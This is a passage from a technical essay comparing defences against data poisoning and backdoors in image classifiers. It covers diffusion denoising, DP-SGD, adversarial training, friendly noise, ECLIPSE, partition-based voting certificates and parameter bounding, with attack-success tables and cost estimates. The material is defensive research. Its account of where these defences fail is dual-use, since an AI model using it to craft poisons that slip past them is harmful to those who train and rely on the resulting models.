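The practical defence also lacks the certificate, which requires a vote among many models. It usually trains only one, or an ensemble of four in the from-scratch tests. One of Hong and colleagues' methods for improving accuracy seems to invalidate the proof as well. They train for ten epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones, and argue that the guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on how the model is trained. But the proof requires that the attacker's changes reach the model only after noise has been added, and the first ten epochs use the images without noise. Starting from a network that somebody else trained on other data avoids this problem.

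### Changing how the model trains

A developer can also leave the images unchanged and make training less sensitive to them. Hong and colleagues compared three such methods with denoising at σ = 0.1, under the same ℓ∞ bound of 16/255.

Differentially private training, usually called DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can change the model. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. The length limit prevents a poison from gaining extra influence by producing an unusually large gradient.

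In adversarial training, the developer searches for the small change to each image that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. Hong and colleagues used seven search steps and a limit of 4/255 on the size of the change. The model learns to rely less on patterns that a small change can create or destroy, including those in many poisons.

The "friendly noise" defence, FrieNDs, adds two kinds of noise to each image. The developer computes the first in advance, choosing it to reduce the model's accuracy as little as possible, and draws the second at random during training. The method relies on ordinary images tolerating noise that disrupts the attacker's precise perturbations.

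| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 7 (93.9) | 4 (76.0) | 5 (74.8) |
| Adversarial training | 96 (90.3) | 2 (66.5) | 6 (69.0) |
| Friendly noise | 10 (90.2) | 8 (87.6) | 14 (87.4) |
| Denoising, σ = 0.1 | 0 (93.5) | 9 (86.5) | 17 (86.0) |

The figures are again attack success rates, with accuracy in brackets. Denoising was the best defence for fine-tuning, but friendly noise gave slightly lower attack success and higher accuracy against both attacks on models trained from scratch. The differences in attack success are too small to mean much with 100 targets per attack. Still, the results don't support the claim in both versions of the abstract that denoising reduces attack success the most and gives the most useful models.

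Adversarial training hardly affected Bullseye Polytope. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the search for a harmful change may add nothing to them. The other two attacks had their lowest or nearly lowest success rates under adversarial training, but a model that is wrong a third of the time would choose the attacker's class for almost 4% of images even without poisoning.

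DP-SGD also comes with a guarantee, which depends on the number of poisons and not on their size. It has two privacy parameters, here called $a$ and $b$. If two datasets differ in one example, then for any outcome of training,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with one dataset}]\;\le\;e^{a}\,\Pr[\text{outcome with the other}]+b.$$

Hong and colleagues used $a=1$ and $b=0.05$. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1.5% chance of giving the attacker's answer. With one poison, the chance is at most $2.72\times0.015+0.05\approx9\%$. Applying the rule again gives limits of 30% for two poisons and 86% for three. With four, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attack. The attack's low success rates with 500 poisons were measured in experiments and don't follow from the privacy guarantee, so a different attack might do better.

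### When every image carries a perturbation

All these attacks altered at most 1% of the data, but in the indiscriminate attacks that *ECLIPSE* studies, the attacker adds a small perturbation to every training image so that the model learns the perturbations instead of the objects. A filter therefore has no clean images to keep. Without a defence, a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 27% across nine such attacks, compared with 95% after clean training.

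Earlier diffusion defences against these attacks assumed that the defender could train or adapt the diffusion model on a large clean dataset. But a defender who had a clean copy of the whole training set would not need to purify the poisoned one. *ECLIPSE* lowers the number of clean images required to about 2,000 for CIFAR-10, equal to 4% of its training set, and to the equivalent of 1.5% for ImageNet. The defender repeats these images to enlarge the set, trains a diffusion model on them from scratch, and uses it to denoise the poisoned data. In the tests, doubling the share of clean images from 4% to 8% lowered average accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because one attack became much harder to remove.

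The paper proves that adding noise never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the poisoned and clean distributions. The theorem doesn't specify how much noise is enough, which depends on the pattern as well as the bound. Suppose the attacker brightens one colour channel by 8/255 across a 32×32 image, and the defender adds noise with σ = 0.25. At each pixel, the noise's standard deviation is eight times the change. Averaging over all 1,024 pixels reduces that standard deviation to $0.25/32\approx0.008$ but leaves the change at 0.031, so a broad tint survives noise that would hide a fine pattern.

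This held in the experiments, where denoising alone gave 84–87% accuracy against three attacks with fine, fragile patterns but only 27–40% against three of the four attacks with broad ones. After denoising, the defence therefore also turns each image grey with probability 0.4 and adds a little fresh noise. Turning images grey removes colour patterns, and the noise disrupts fine patterns that the diffusion model has preserved as image content. Average accuracy over the eight existing attacks rose from 60% with denoising alone to 84% with all three steps.

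| Defence | Average accuracy under nine attacks | Accuracy with clean training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 95.0% |
| DP-SGD | 27.3% | not reported |
| Adversarial training | 75.6% | 89.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| *ECLIPSE* | 83.7% | 90.4% |

DP-SGD made no difference, presumably because limiting the influence of each example doesn't help when all of them contain the perturbation. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, did surprisingly well for a standard image operation that needs no clean data. On ImageNet, it reached 61.9%, compared with 62.1% for the diffusion method.

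The last column also matters to a developer who can't tell whether anyone has poisoned the data, because using this defence on clean CIFAR-10 data lowers accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. The defence can even lower accuracy during an attack. Under one of the nine attacks, which was designed to defeat adversarial training, an undefended model had 86.6% accuracy and a defended model had 77.2%.

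The ninth attack in the table tests the defence against an attacker who knows the structure of the diffusion network and the two extra steps. The attacker computed perturbations against a classifier built from that network, and the defended model still reached 82.6%. But the attacker's objective left out the process of adding noise and removing it over many steps, so the test provides little evidence about perturbations optimised to survive that process.

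*ECLIPSE* was less effective against convolution-based perturbations, which blend each pixel with its neighbours and have no norm bound. According to the paper, this is because diffusion models can only purify perturbations with a limited norm. The result is direct evidence that removing the bound can make a poison harder to erase, even though it also makes the poison easier to notice.

### Guarantees that limit the number of poisons

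Some defences don't depend on how much an attacker changes each example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A hash function turns each example's content into a number, which determines the part it goes into. Adding an example can't move any other example to a different part, so one inserted poison reaches only one model and can change only that model's vote.

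Suppose 250 models classify a photograph of a cat, and 140 vote "cat", 90 vote "dog" and 20 vote for other classes. "Cat" leads "dog" by 50 votes. A poison that turns one vote from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead by two, so 25 poisons can at most produce a tie at 115 votes each. In the method described in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), a tie goes to the class with the lower number, which in CIFAR-10 is "cat". The prediction is therefore safe against any 25 inserted poisons, but a 26th could change it.

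In general, a class $c$ with $n_c$ votes is safe against

$$\min_{c'\ne c}\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-\mathbf 1[c'<c]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the last term in the numerator is 1 if the rival class wins ties and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing image can affect two models, because the altered version may hash to a different part. It therefore counts as one deletion and one insertion, and the cat photograph is safe against 12 alterations.

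The guarantee is the same whether each poison is random noise with a false label or a faintly altered photograph with a true one. An attacker therefore cannot weaken the certificate by making larger changes to the data or by hiding the poisons. The vote also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger does not fool a model trained without poisoned data.

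The guarantee covers few poisons on difficult tasks. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10 they did so against only nine, or 0.018% of the training set, while the attacks in the denoising experiments used 500. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves 200 images for each model, and a network can't learn to recognise ten kinds of object very well from so few. With fewer parts the models are better, but each poison then affects a larger share of the vote.

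*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes using each training example in several models, assigned by a fixed pattern. One poisoned example can then change several votes, but the defender knows in advance which votes those are, and the models have more data to learn from.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a second round of voting. The two classes with the most first-round votes advance, and every model then votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. Suppose "cat" gets 100 first-round votes, "dog" gets 80, and the other eight classes share the remaining 70. Without a run-off, the lead of 20 would protect against only about ten poisons. If 60 of those 70 models prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round ends 160 to 90, and an attacker would need about 35 poisons to reverse it. The defender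 also has to check that the attacker can't use fewer poisons to change which classes reach the second round. Applied to an improved version of the partition method, the run-off raised the best certified results by about 12–27%.

Hong and colleagues tried the run-off method against 500 poisons, far more than it could certify. Witches' Brew succeeded 10% of the time and Sleeper Agent 12%, about the same as with denoising at σ = 0.1, but the run-off method's accuracy was only about 70%. They couldn't use the method against Bullseye Polytope, which needs a pretrained network, because it trains its models from scratch.

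Better voting may not improve these defences much further. If a model needs $n$ examples to be reliable, then $N$ examples are enough for only about $N/n$ reliable models, and an attacker has to corrupt roughly half of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, stronger guarantees will have to come mainly from models that need less data.

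### Bounding the trained parameters

Another method certifies an ordinary model without adding noise, splitting the data or changing the training algorithm. At every training step, the defender calculates a range that must contain each parameter, whatever the attacker does within stated limits. After training, the defender checks the worst prediction that parameters in those ranges could give. The method can certify against indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors, whether the poisons are bounded or unbounded.

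A model with one parameter shows how the two cases differ. Suppose training uses batches of 100 examples and a step size of 0.1, and at most one example in each batch is a poison. If a bounded change to an image can alter its gradient by at most 0.05, the poison can shift the parameter by at most

$$\frac{0.1\times0.05}{100}=0.00005$$

in one step. If the example can be anything, some other limit on the gradient is necessary. Suppose training clips every gradient to between −1 and 1. The poison can then change the gradient by up to 2 and shift the parameter by 0.002, or forty times as much. Over 1,000 steps these shifts could add up to 0.05 in the bounded case and 2 in the unbounded one.

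The real ranges grow faster than this, because each later gradient depends on a parameter whose value is already uncertain. They also include parameter values that no attack could produce, because the exact set is too difficult to calculate. The method's developers have applied it to data on energy consumption, medical images and autonomous driving. Unlike voting among separate models, the method can give a stronger guarantee when the poisons are bounded, because smaller changes to each example produce narrower ranges.

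### Cost compared with one filtering pass

A filter that uses a public encoder runs one network once on each image and then compares the results. Denoising for a single model is similar, except that the network is a diffusion model. Denoising also avoids the second round of training that spectral signatures need. The other defences here need more computation, in most cases much more.

| Defence | Main extra work |
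|---|---|
| Denoising, one model | One run of a diffusion model per image |
| *ECLIPSE* | 250,000 training steps for the diffusion model, then 100 denoising steps per image |
| Friendly noise | Computing noise for every image before training |
| Adversarial training, seven search steps | Seven extra gradient calculations for every training step |
| DP-SGD | Roughly ten times the training time |
| Run-off election | 250 models to train and to run on every input |
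| Certified denoising | Thousands of complete training runs |
| Bounding the parameters | Calculating ranges for all parameters at every training step |

When the voting models are trained on separate parts of the data, each example trains only one of the 250 models, so training them all for the usual number of epochs processes no more images than training one model on the full dataset. However, every later prediction requires running 250 networks instead of one. For a service that answers millions of requests, this extra computation could soon exceed the computation needed to filter the data and train again.

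These defences also don't reveal whether an attack took place. A filter that finds even a few poisons can alert the developer to their source. A developer who denoises everything might block the attack without noticing it, and so would have no reason to stop accepting data from the person responsible.
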